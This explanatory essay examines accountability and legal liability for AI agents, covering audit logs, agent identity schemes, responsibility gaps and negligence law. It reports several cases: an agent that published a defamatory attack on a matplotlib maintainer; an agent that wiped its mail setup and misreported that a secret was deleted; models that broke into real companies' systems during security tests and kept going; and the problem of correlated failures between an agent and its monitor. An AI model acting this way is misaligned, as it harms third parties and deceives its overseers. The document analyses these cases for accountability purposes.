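1. **Trace the delegation.** The records show who gave authority to whom, with what limits. Later parties may add to the chain but may not remove or reorder earlier entries.
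2. **Establish the permission in force.** She starts with the first grant and applies each change in turn. The agent had permission at 01:55 and had lost it by 02:10. A database of current permissions would show only that it has none now.
3. **Identify the action.** The record gives the operation, the agent, the person it acted for and the authority it used.
4. **Confirm the effect.** The supplier records the request as it arrived, not as the agent described it, and records what happened next.
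5. **Check for alterations.** She compares the records with receipts from a transparency log, a register that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones.

One simple way to build such a log is to store a fingerprint with each record, computed from that record and the fingerprint before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, record *n*)

Here H is the hash function that produces the fingerprints. If somebody edits the 01:55 record, its fingerprint changes and so does every later one. Anyone who kept a later fingerprint can detect the edit.

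The firm can still register a false record, and a receipt proves only that the record existed when the log registered it. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore add optional attestation, which is signed evidence of what software produced the record and how it was configured at the time.

They also want a separate auditing service to keep the records instead of the agent. Alternatively, each agent could keep its own records and send copies to the agent it is dealing with. This avoids connecting to an outside store but requires more trust in each agent's operator.

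Even the full design doesn't solve the problem of a supplier that refuses to record what happened, or of organisations that all collude. It also can't explain why a model made a particular choice. In the flight example, the records might show that the traveller's agent asked for the cheapest fare and the agency's agent then asked the airline for business class. The traveller could use this to demand a refund from the agency, but nobody would know why the agency's model had changed the request.

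#### The AUDIT proposal

The September draft is a plan for future standards and has no formal standing at the IETF. Its field names are placeholders, and it lists the record formats that still need to be specified.

In May 2026 the IETF received a request for a session on this work, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026). It declined the request on 6 July, but AUDIT had a "birds of a feather" session, an exploratory meeting that can lead to a working group, at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. The 90-minute agenda included half an hour of open discussion on the scope and charter of a possible group, and excluded presentations of proposed solutions. Until a group agrees on formats, a firm that wants records its suppliers can read has to work out the details with them directly.

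### Program, instance, copy and sub-agent

Each of these records names an agent, but it isn't obvious what the name should refer to. Arbel and colleagues imagine a homeowner in 2030 who lets an AI assistant improve her internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because something in the group used a defence contractor's wireless network. By then the small agents no longer exist. The assistant traces one decision to an agent that gave a program name and build number, but nobody claims that agent.

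| What the name refers to | Example | What it helps with | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Purchasing agent, version 4.2 | Withdrawing a faulty version | Many firms may run the same version |
| Running instance | The process that started at 22:00 on Monday | Finding which process sent an order | The process may be gone by morning |
| Copy | A second process started from the first one's saved memory | Separating what each did after the split | Both have the same memory of earlier orders |
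| Sub-agent | The stock-checker, when it works for the purchasing agent | Following authority down a chain | The same program may be in charge of another job |

A useful record would identify the program's version, the instance, and the party that started that instance. If the instance is a copy, the record should also identify the original and give the time of the split. The build number in the story identifies the program but not the instance that acted.

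#### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two purposes of identification. *Thin identity* connects each action to a person. *Thick identity* sorts AI systems into lasting units with stable, coherent goals. They argue that the law will need both because people often can't foresee or prevent what their agents do, and in those cases the law could try to deter the agents directly.

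A penalty can deter an agent only if it interferes with that agent's goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna gets the blame for everything and Betty doesn't care about her, Betty has no reason to behave. If each twin is happy as long as either one succeeds, punishing only one of them deters neither. Copies of an agent could resemble either pair. The article also cites a case in Brazil where a DNA test could not establish which of two identical twins was a child's father, and neither would admit it. The court ordered both to pay child support.

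They propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AIs run. It would hold its own money and computing power, and the law would recognise an action as the A-corp's only if it carried the A-corp's digital certificate. The certificate would be traceable to the human owners, which provides thin identity. Thick identity is supposed to develop over time, because the AIs in charge would avoid sharing control with AIs that had other goals and might waste the A-corp's resources, and because badly run A-corps would go out of business.

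The first half of this proposal resembles existing company registration, but the second half predicts how a market that doesn't yet exist would work, and it depends on agents having goals stable enough for losing money to matter to them. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives, but responding to a penalty in a short exercise is much easier than protecting a budget for years. Resolving the order for the wrong bearings requires only thin identity, because once the supplier traces the agent to the firm, the firm can correct or withdraw the order.

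### Ways to tie an agent to a person

One approach gives the agent a credential from its owner. In Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, an agent's identity has four layers:

- a fingerprint of its model;
- measurements of how it behaves over time;
- a cryptographic identifier that it controls; and
- a time-limited delegation from a responsible person.

If somebody secretly replaced the model, the agent's behaviour should stop matching its registered fingerprint. An owner who often switches models for legitimate reasons would have to keep the fingerprint up to date. The scheme doesn't need a central registrar, which suits agents that appear and disappear quickly on many platforms. But Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register valid identifiers at almost no cost, so a valid identifier is little use to a victim unless somebody has checked that a real,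 reachable person is behind it.

*Architecture for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance* (Beyer, 2026) instead starts every delegation chain at a "human identity root", the person who ultimately bears responsibility. All copies of an agent lead back to the same root. The root is a role rather than a universal identity number, so a person can use different identifiers in different places. Beyer leaves open how a service would verify the person. The proposal, an individual submission to the IETF, reached its expiry date in October 2026. It fits a private user better than a firm, which has to name another sponsor if the responsible person changes jobs.

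A third approach is a legal register. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), under which an AI system would be registered as a legal object attached to one or more legal persons, a term that normally includes companies. Software would check the system's actions against the contracts and laws that apply to it. The paper argues that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority.

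A register would probably help an injured person most, because it could lead her to a party she can sue. It would also be the hardest of the three to set up, because someone has to run it and legislatures have to give it legal force. Blycha and colleagues list the register's governance, participants outside the system and the lack of empirical testing among the proposal's limits and open questions.

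All three approaches miss owners who don't enrol. People with bad intentions have a reason to avoid enrolling. Arbel and colleagues point out that careful users have one too, because anyone who runs an agent risks liability and is safer if others can't trace the agent to them. They conclude that voluntary adoption won't be enough. Blycha and colleagues argue that organisations should admit only registered agents. That could work for a supplier's ordering system, but an agent that clicks through a website the way a person does may get past the check.

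### The privacy cost of tracing

Records that connect agents to people also expose people who have done nothing wrong. Flanagan gives the example of a traveller who wants a flight that accommodates a medical condition, fits her budget and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. Her instructions to an agent reveal all of this, and services that see the same identifier could combine what they know about her, much as advertisers have tracked people across websites.

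Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest several ways to reduce this risk:

- The transparency log could store only a fingerprint of a conversation, with the text kept elsewhere.
- Each service could see a different identifier for the same agent.
- The identifier that links the records could be readable only by an auditor.
- When a record leaves an organisation, a meaningless reference could replace the list of everyone involved, and only that organisation would be able to look up the names.

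These measures have drawbacks. A log entry that contains only a fingerprint still reveals when something happened. And if each shop sees a different identifier for the same agent, two shops it has defrauded may not realise they are looking for the same culprit.

Another possibility is to disclose the owner's name only in a dispute. An issuer would verify the owner's identity and give the agent a different pseudonym for each service. Each service would know that the issuer had verified the owner, but not who the owner was. If the agent caused harm, the victim could take the pseudonym and evidence to a court, which could order the issuer to reveal the name.

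This would protect the traveller from the airline, but the issuer would hold a list of names that thieves and governments might want. Two organisations could each keep half of the information needed to identify an owner, so neither could do it alone. A company might bring a weak claim just to unmask a critic, so the court would need to examine the evidence before ordering disclosure. Because that takes time, the service must be able to block the agent without knowing whose it is.

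### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun, whose operator was unknown, offered a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him, as Willison (2026) noted on 12 February. The post accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

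Shambaugh investigated in a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog, beginning with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Records from GitHub, where matplotlib is developed, showed that the agent's account had been active day and night for 59 hours. The attack appeared eight hours in, and an apology followed before the 59 hours were up.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, as reported in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator called the agent a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. The agent ran on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they usually answered the agent's questions about comments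 with messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". But the operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down". The file's text invited the agent to edit it, and the operator did not know when the "Don't stand down" instruction had appeared or changed.

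#### What the evidence could establish

Shambaugh gave odds for three explanations on The Shamblog:

| Explanation | His odds | Some of his evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without direction | 75% | It researched and wrote the posts too quickly for a person, and they contained obvious factual errors |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator could message the agent throughout and may have invented the published file |
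| A person pretended to be an agent | 5% | Nobody had seen an attack of this kind before |

These are the victim's own estimates, and he also gave evidence against the explanation he preferred. GitHub's records were good evidence of what the account did there and when. But to choose between the first two explanations, an investigator would need the operator's messages to the agent and every earlier version of the personality file. The model companies might have had parts of the conversation, but no outsider had all of it.

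Shambaugh needed a name, so that he had someone to hold to account, and a complete set of those messages, which could have shown who decided on the attack. A register would have supplied only the name. He called for rules on identifying agents, tracing their owners and making operators liable.

The agent's own account was little help. In a comment, it wrote that its operator had told it to stop wasting effort on arguments only after the attack, but it also claimed to have deployed itself and given itself that guidance. Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, calls the comment confused and advises readers not to rely on it much.

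Before the operator appeared, Shambaugh had proposed a way to check any claim of ownership. The claimant would send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove control of the account without revealing the claimant's name, but it would not prove who had controlled the agent on the night of the attack or what instructions that person had given.

While the operator remained anonymous, the news site Ars Technica published an article about the case containing quotes that AI had fabricated and attributed to Shambaugh. The site withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh saw this as accountability working properly, because readers knew whom to blame and could press the site to do better.

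Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to preserve the agent's account as a public record. The operator then deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). That stopped the agent, but it may have destroyed the messages and file history that could have shown who decided on the attack. The operator could have stopped the agent without losing that evidence by suspending the machine and copying its disk.

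## Whether anyone is responsible for what nobody chose

Suppose the investigator recovers every record of the order for the wrong bearings and can show that no person picked the 6206. The firm has still spent $1,800 on bearings that don't fit, and the packing line has stood idle for a day. When the director asks who is responsible, he could mean any of four things.

### Four senses of responsibility

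| Sense | Question | Answer for the bearings |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Whose conduct led to the outcome? | The manager, the IT department, the vendor, the model's developer and the supplier all contributed |
| Blame | Whose faulty conduct led to it? | Perhaps the manager, for a vague message, or perhaps nobody |
| Answerability | Who has to explain it, and to whom? | The manager to the director, if she is the agent's sponsor |
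| Payment | Who bears the cost? | The firm, unless the supplier takes the bearings back |

Often only some of the four apply. A careful driver who hits a child running out from behind a parked van has caused an injury but is not to blame for it. She still has to explain to the police what happened, and her insurer may have to pay.

The table's definition of blame follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg's, under which a person is to blame for a harm if she caused it through a faulty action. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) also uses his account. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often confuse responsibility with liability, and then overlook the question of who must answer.

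### Accountability as a relationship

The usual name for answerability is accountability. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is the person or body entitled to question the actor. The relationship exists when:

- the actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum;
- the forum can ask questions and pass judgement; and
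- the actor may face consequences.

The consequences can be a fine, a dismissal or just a damaged reputation. Nobody has to impose them, but they have to be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. A firm that publishes its agent's logs is transparent but not yet accountable, since nobody in particular can demand an explanation. The forum that demands one can be a court, an auditor or a journalist, as well as the actor's boss or customer.

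Cooper and colleagues add that anyone to blame for a harm should almost always have to answer for it, but other people may have to answer too, because of their position, their money or their ability to explain what happened. The purchasing manager could owe the director an explanation even if her message had been perfectly clear.

### The responsibility gap

With ordinary machines, blame follows the instruction manual. If a candle burns a house down in normal use, the owner is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that machines that learn upset this arrangement, because no manual can list what they will do. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

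1. A person is to blame for an act only if she had enough control over it and knew enough of the relevant facts.
2. Nobody has enough control over, or knowledge of, some of the particular acts of a learning machine.
3. Nobody is to blame for those acts.

One of his examples is a lift system that learns a building's traffic patterns by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but it could not have predicted this wait. It also could not have removed such mistakes beforehand, because the system learns by making them.

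Matthias's argument concerns machines that keep learning while they work. The model behind a purchasing agent may stay fixed between releases, so the vendor can at least test the version that customers will use. But the agent's behaviour also depends on what it reads and the notes it keeps, and some agents can rewrite their own operating instructions, so the argument still applies to purchasing agents, though with less force.

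Matthias applies his conclusion to legal liability as well as blame, which goes further than his premises allow. An insurer can pay for damage from a storm that nobody controlled, and the director can demand an explanation from a manager who did nothing wrong.

#### Control at an earlier point

A person who lights a bonfire on a windy day chooses to light it, even though she can't control where the sparks land. Similarly, the firm chose to deploy the purchasing agent, wrote the parts list and decided which orders needed approval. Matthias allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but treats this as a separate point.

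A defender of the gap can press that distinction. Suppose two firms deploy the same agent equally carelessly, but it orders the wrong bearings for only one of them. If the fault lies in careless deployment, both firms are equally to blame, and the bad order adds no further blame. But people ordinarily blame the woman with the bonfire for the neighbour's burnt barn as well as for lighting the fire.

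The harder case is a careful firm that ran a thousand trial orders, set sensible limits and still got a bad order. Nobody made an earlier mistake, so nobody is to blame. That may be no more troubling than an ordinary accident. Matthias himself describes a technician who loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, and he accepts that nobody is responsible and society shares the cost.

But some of what agents do looks less like a storm, which is nobody's fault. One agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh that a human author would have been to blame for. Somebody in his position may reasonably want more than compensation.

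#### How much anyone must foresee

The firm could easily have predicted that the agent would sometimes order the wrong part, though not that it would order the 6206 on that particular night. Matthias rejects statistical knowledge of this kind on the grounds that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors. But blame doesn't usually require a guarantee. A firm that saw its agent choose the wrong bearing in 70 of 100 trials and deployed it anyway could hardly claim ignorance.

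This reply is risky because any harm is foreseeable if it is described broadly enough. "The agent might do something bad" is always true and gives the firm nothing to act on. A better test is whether the foreseeable harm was specific enough to suggest a precaution. For example, a firm that foresees its agent ordering the wrong parts can check each order against the machine's manual. But hardly any purchasing manager would think to guard against her agent publishing an attack on a supplier's employee.

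Testing can also give owners false confidence. In *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study of live agents, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues asked one agent for a Social Security number contained in an email, and it refused. When they asked for the whole email instead, it disclosed the number along with bank details. An owner who had tested only the direct request would have concluded that the number was safe.

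#### Answering without being to blame

A person can also agree beforehand to answer for whatever an agent does. Ministers do this for departments whose daily work they never see. The purchasing manager could accept the same role, provided she knew what she was taking on and could find out what the agent had done. This does not close the gap in blame, but it gives somebody a duty to investigate, explain and put things right.

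It has two weaknesses. An apology from someone who did nothing wrong may seem meaningless to the victim, and the firm could give the role to a junior employee who has no power to change anything.

### The problem of many hands

Blame can be hard to place even when many people had control over something. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands and listed it among four barriers to accountability for computers. Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum, apply all four to machine learning.

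In the case of the bearings, for example, the manager, the IT department, the supplier, the vendor and the developer all influenced the agent's choice. The vendor hadn't told the agent to ask when two parts seemed to fit, and the developer had trained a model that guessed. If any one of the five had acted differently, the firm might have received the right part. But each did something ordinary, and each can blame the other four.

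One reply to this worry, published in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), is that inquiries, inquests and tribunals have often divided responsibility for disasters with many causes, at least for legal and practical purposes. Blaming one party also doesn't have to reduce the blame on another, so the manager can be fully answerable for her message and the vendor fully answerable for its settings.

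Nissenbaum's other barriers count against Matthias. One is treating bugs as inevitable, which lets developers dismiss errors they could have prevented. Another is blaming the computer. Matthias says that a learning system's mistakes are unavoidable and belong to the machine, and a careless developer could use that claim as an excuse. Some mistakes are unavoidable, but a developer who says a particular mistake was unavoidable should have to show it.

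The last barrier is ownership without liability, in which software companies use their terms of service to escape responsibility. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, is more accepting of such terms. He assigns responsibility to whoever accepts something and acts on it. The agent doesn't have to follow the model's suggestion, and the agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent. A user who has agreed to use a tool at her own risk is responsible for using it safely, though the provider is still responsible for serious bugs.

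This clearly makes the firm responsible for the bearings. But applied strictly, it would also make the supplier responsible for accepting an order that looked normal, which the supplier was free to refuse but had no reason to.

#### Where philosophers disagree

The philosopher Robert Sparrow reached a conclusion like Matthias's in 2007. If an autonomous weapon commits a war crime, he argued, it may be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander and pointless to blame the machine. Other philosophers deny that there is a gap, because they trace each act back to people who designed, bought or deployed the system. Still others distinguish gaps in blame, in explaining oneself to the people affected, in answering to the public, and in the duty to prevent harm.

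Dividing the responsibility gap into separate kinds seems right. A gap in blame will sometimes remain after everyone has taken reasonable care, and no procedure can fill it without blaming someone unfairly. The other gaps exist mostly because organisations have not yet made it anyone's job to fill them.

### Whether the power to revoke is control

Matthias's second premise looks weaker if somebody can revoke the agent's credential at any moment. One might think that whoever can stop an agent controls it, and so is to blame for what it does.

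Suppose that a hijacked purchasing agent places one small bad order a minute from 01:00, and that its tokens expire five minutes after revocation.

| Time | What happens | Bad orders | Who could have prevented them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01:00–01:10 | Nothing looks wrong yet | 10 | Whoever set the agent's limits |
| 01:10–01:25 | A warning appears while the on-call owner deals with another alarm | 15 | Whoever decided how many people were on duty |
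| 01:25–01:30 | She investigates, then revokes the credential | 5 | The on-call owner, by revoking first and investigating later |
| 01:30–01:35 | The credential works until it expires | 5 | Whoever chose the length of the exposure window |

The power to revoke gave the on-call owner control over five of the 35 orders. The rest depended on decisions that other people had made in daylight, possibly months before. By 01:30 nobody could stop the last five, but the firm can't treat them as bad luck, because it chose tokens that would keep working. (The choice may have been reasonable. Shorter windows have costs.)

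When an agent does its damage in seconds, a supervisor has no control over that damage and can only prevent the agent's next act.

Several firms may also be able to stop the same agent, but a firm can be blamed for not stopping it only if it knew what the agent was doing and had some duty to act. If all of them notice, each may wait for another to act first, which again raises the problem of many hands.

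If being able to stop an agent made a firm responsible for everything the agent did, the firm could escape that responsibility by giving up the ability. Deploying an agent that nobody can stop must therefore itself count as a fault.

#### Letting software keep watch

A second AI model could watch the agent all night. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, explains why this may help less than expected. Let *b* be the chance that the agent makes a particular kind of mistake in a given situation, and *t* the chance that the monitor misses it. The chance that a mistake gets through is

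*P* = E[*b*] E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

where E is the average over all situations, and the covariance, Cov, is positive if the same situations tend to defeat both models.

Suppose the agent gets 20 in every 1,000 orders wrong, and the monitor misses 10% of mistakes that testers plant independently. If the agent and the monitor fail independently, two bad orders get through. If they run on the same model and misread the same catalogue, the monitor might miss half of the agent's own mistakes, and ten would get through. Studies of pairs of models suggest that models fail together, but Ghanem treats it as a hypothesis that this happens when models build, defend and test the same software.

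Ghanem concludes that different kinds of software can do much of the checking, but people must still decide what the system is supposed to do, be accountable for it and be able to halt it as a last resort.

### The moral crumple zone

The person with the stop button may get the blame whether or not she had any control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares her to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

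One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the tank the operators used as a guide stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted.

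Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made the accident worse, as Elish accepts, but designers had built a control room that misled them, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe where the accident began.

Elish sees the same pattern in the case of the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The driver's job was to watch the car drive itself and take over in an emergency. When Elish was writing, the driver faced possible manslaughter charges.

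An on-call owner worn down by false alarms is in a similar position. When she dismisses a real one, the log records her name and the time, but not who set the alarm's threshold. To judge whether she was in control, the firm should ask if she had the information to recognise the problem, enough time to act and permission to stop the agent. If she had all three but was watching a film, she is to blame, and calling her a crumple zone would wrongly excuse her.

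### The agent that wiped its own mail setup

Shapira and colleagues set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal AI assistants. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, a chat channel and unrestricted use of the command line. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The study reports eleven cases of failure and several attacks that the agents resisted. It was designed to find what can go wrong and doesn't estimate how often.

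In the first case, a researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to keep a password secret, and later to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it suggested resetting the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. The researcher approved, and approved again when the agent checked with her. The agent then wiped its local mail setup without consulting its owner, who had to reinstall the setup by hand. It also reported that the secret was gone, although the email was still in the account at the mail provider.

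Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault and list five candidates:

- the person who made the request;
- the agent;
- the owner, who hadn't set access controls;
- the framework's developers, who allowed unrestricted commands; and
- the model's provider.

They don't choose among them. They conclude that responsibility for such systems is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs", and that builders and deployers should at least state what human oversight exists, what it can achieve and which failures remain.

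The conclusion fairly describes the technology, but this case is less mysterious than it suggests. A person asked for the reset and confirmed it twice, so it is an example of the problem of many hands more than of an act nobody chose. Blaming her would be odd, because she was a tester whom the study had invited to cause trouble, but an outsider who did the same to a stranger's agent would be an obvious candidate for blame. The owner could also have foreseen that an agent with unrestricted commands might delete something important, and he suffered the loss when it did.

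### Models that entered real systems during tests

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has disclosed cases in which no person asked for the particular harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (Horne, 2026) reports that in one case a model uploaded malware that ran on 15 systems.

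#### The misconfiguration

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the misconfiguration was in a third party's test environment. *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests* (Moyo, 2026) names Irregular as the testing partner. Irregular is the natural party to explain how the environment became connected. Anthropic has to explain why it relied on the environment being sealed, since it deliberately ran the models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

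A model that has its safeguards off and is instructed to break into computers is dangerous if it can reach the internet. That danger is specific enough to suggest checking the connection, without either company having to predict which organisation a model would enter.

#### The conduct

The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why they continued their tasks once they had. Anthropic judged that they had discounted evidence that their environment was real and had acted recklessly in pursuing their tasks. Anthropic trained the models, so it is accountable for that behaviour regardless of what its partner did. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access, so the misconfiguration can't be the whole explanation.

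Anthropic could have stopped these tests at any moment if it had known what was happening. The fourth incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its power to stop the tests gave it little control during those seven months because nobody knew of a reason to use it, although Anthropic could have searched its records sooner.

Anthropic also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For an initial eight weeks, the agreement gave METR wide access to records and let employees share confidential information with it. METR therefore has much of what Bovens requires of a forum, though the consequences it can impose are mostly reputational. The organisations whose systems the models entered have a stronger claim to an explanation. Anthropic notified them, but being notified does not by itself give them the right to ask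 questions.

### Holding the AI itself to account

If an AI made the choice, one could try to hold the AI responsible. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, a Google DeepMind paper, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) suggest doing so for some agents without settling whether those agents are conscious. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so a court could penalise an agent that has no right to vote.

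Leibo and colleagues take the law of ships as their model. A shipowner may be abroad or hidden behind several companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay a claim. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If the agent causes harm, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software.

The comparison with ships works best for compensation. Arresting a ship brings its owner to court because ships are expensive and hard to replace, whereas anyone with a copy of an agent can restart it. Seizing the agent's funds would still compensate the victim, and nobody would have to believe that the agent was to blame or that it minds losing the money.

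Burgess would also extend responsibility to AI agents where tracing it to people becomes impractical. He imagines the law treating an agent first as an object, then as a minor and eventually as a responsible individual. But firms could use the agent as a scapegoat long before it reached the last stage.

In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) objects to saying that OpenAI's agents "went rogue" when they broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026. DeBardeleben argues that people had told the system to pursue advanced hacking, reduced its tendency to refuse and relied on containment that failed, and that the system kept pursuing the goal they had given it.

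DeBardeleben also doubts that penalties can deter an agent the way they deter a person. A human night buyer knows before she places an order that she could lose her job for carelessness. The purchasing agent has no job or reputation to lose. Engineers can retrain it or shut it down afterwards, and that may prevent the next mistake, but the prospect did not make the agent more careful when it chose the 6206. Even an agent that predicts an order will lead to its shutdown may have no stake in avoiding that outcome.

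DeBardeleben would therefore build the pressure into the agent's surroundings, so that the program that proposes an action is never the only one to approve and audit it. DeBardeleben warns developers against trying to give agents a stake by making them care about staying in operation, because such agents would have a reason to hide their mistakes and resist being shut down.

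## Who is legally liable

No legal system yet treats an AI agent as a person whom a victim can sue. When an agent causes a loss, the victim can recover it only from a person or a company. Apart from a contract claim, the victim has four main routes, and none requires that anyone approved the particular act.

| Route | What the claimant must prove | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed her a duty of care and broke it, and this caused harm of a foreseeable kind | The careless party or its insurer |
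| Defective product | The product was defective, and the defect caused the harm | The manufacturer |
| Liability for another's acts | An employee or legal agent wronged her while doing the defendant's work | The employer |
| Sector rules | The defendant broke a rule that governs its trade and, for compensation, that the breach caused her loss | The regulated firm |

### Negligence

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. For example, a deployer might give an agent more access than its job needs, a vendor might ship it with unsafe settings, or a developer might release a model without warning of a fault it had found in testing. Claimants have to show which of them was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. They rarely have the permission records and test results when they file, although a court can order the defendant to hand them over.

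Blycha and colleagues argue that a deployer can be liable even if, as defendants will often claim, nobody could have predicted what the agent did, because only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the precise way it came about. They cite, among other cases, *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 ruling of Britain's House of Lords. Workers had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a boy was severely burned when one fell in and exploded. The defendant was liable because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was not. By the same reasoning, a deployer that knows agents sometimes delete files cannot escape liability by arguing that it did not know which file an agent would delete. They apply this even to agents that staff use without approval, because company directors have a duty to find out what is happening in their companies.

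In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an early case about a chatbot, the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-fare flight for his grandmother's funeral and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused him the discount because its policy required him to apply before the flight. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy. According to *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a state bill, the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected these arguments and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02 in damages and fees. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.

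The case is well known but has limited authority, because it was decided by a small claims tribunal whose decisions do not bind courts. The airline could also have checked the chatbot's answer against a page on its own website, whereas there may be no such page to check when an agent chooses between two bearings.

Negligence law also protects people's bodies and property better than their money. In the United States and many other common-law countries, a business that suffers a purely financial loss usually has to rely on its contracts, though there are exceptions, such as when a customer acted on careless advice. A driver whose foot is crushed by a warehouse door under an agent's control therefore has a much better claim than a firm whose agent bought useless parts.

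### California's bar on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) rules out the argument that Air Canada tried. A defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. This covers a model's developer, a vendor that adapts the model and a deployer that only uses the result. Counsel Stack's legal database entry, *California § 1714.46*, gives the effective date as 1 January 2026.

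Several defences remain. A defendant can still argue that:

- something other than the AI caused the harm;
- the harm was not foreseeable; or
- another party, possibly the claimant, was partly or wholly at fault.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee notes that the claimant must still prove every element of her case. Suppose a criminal plants an instruction that makes a clinic's email agent send a patient's records to a stranger. The clinic may not defend itself by saying that the agent acted alone, but it may argue that the vendor hid a known weakness or that the clinic took every precaution a careful clinic would take.

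The barred argument, "the AI did it by itself", may be hard to distinguish from a permitted one, "nobody could have foreseen that the AI would do it", because both rest on much the same facts. Two industry groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed an earlier version because they feared that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. According to a later analysis for the California Legislature, amendments on 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence the bill did not affect. The committee had found no defendant that had ever won with the autonomy defence. The law creates no new liability, and one of the bill's supporters conceded that it would not make a claimant's case any easier to prove.

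The rules for sharing fault among defendants can affect how much a victim collects. Suppose a jury finds a financial loss of $100,000 and assigns 60% of the fault to the deployer, 30% to the vendor and 10% to the victim. The victim can recover $90,000, and in California she can generally collect all of it from either defendant. If the vendor is bankrupt, the deployer ends up paying the vendor's share.

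### Defective products

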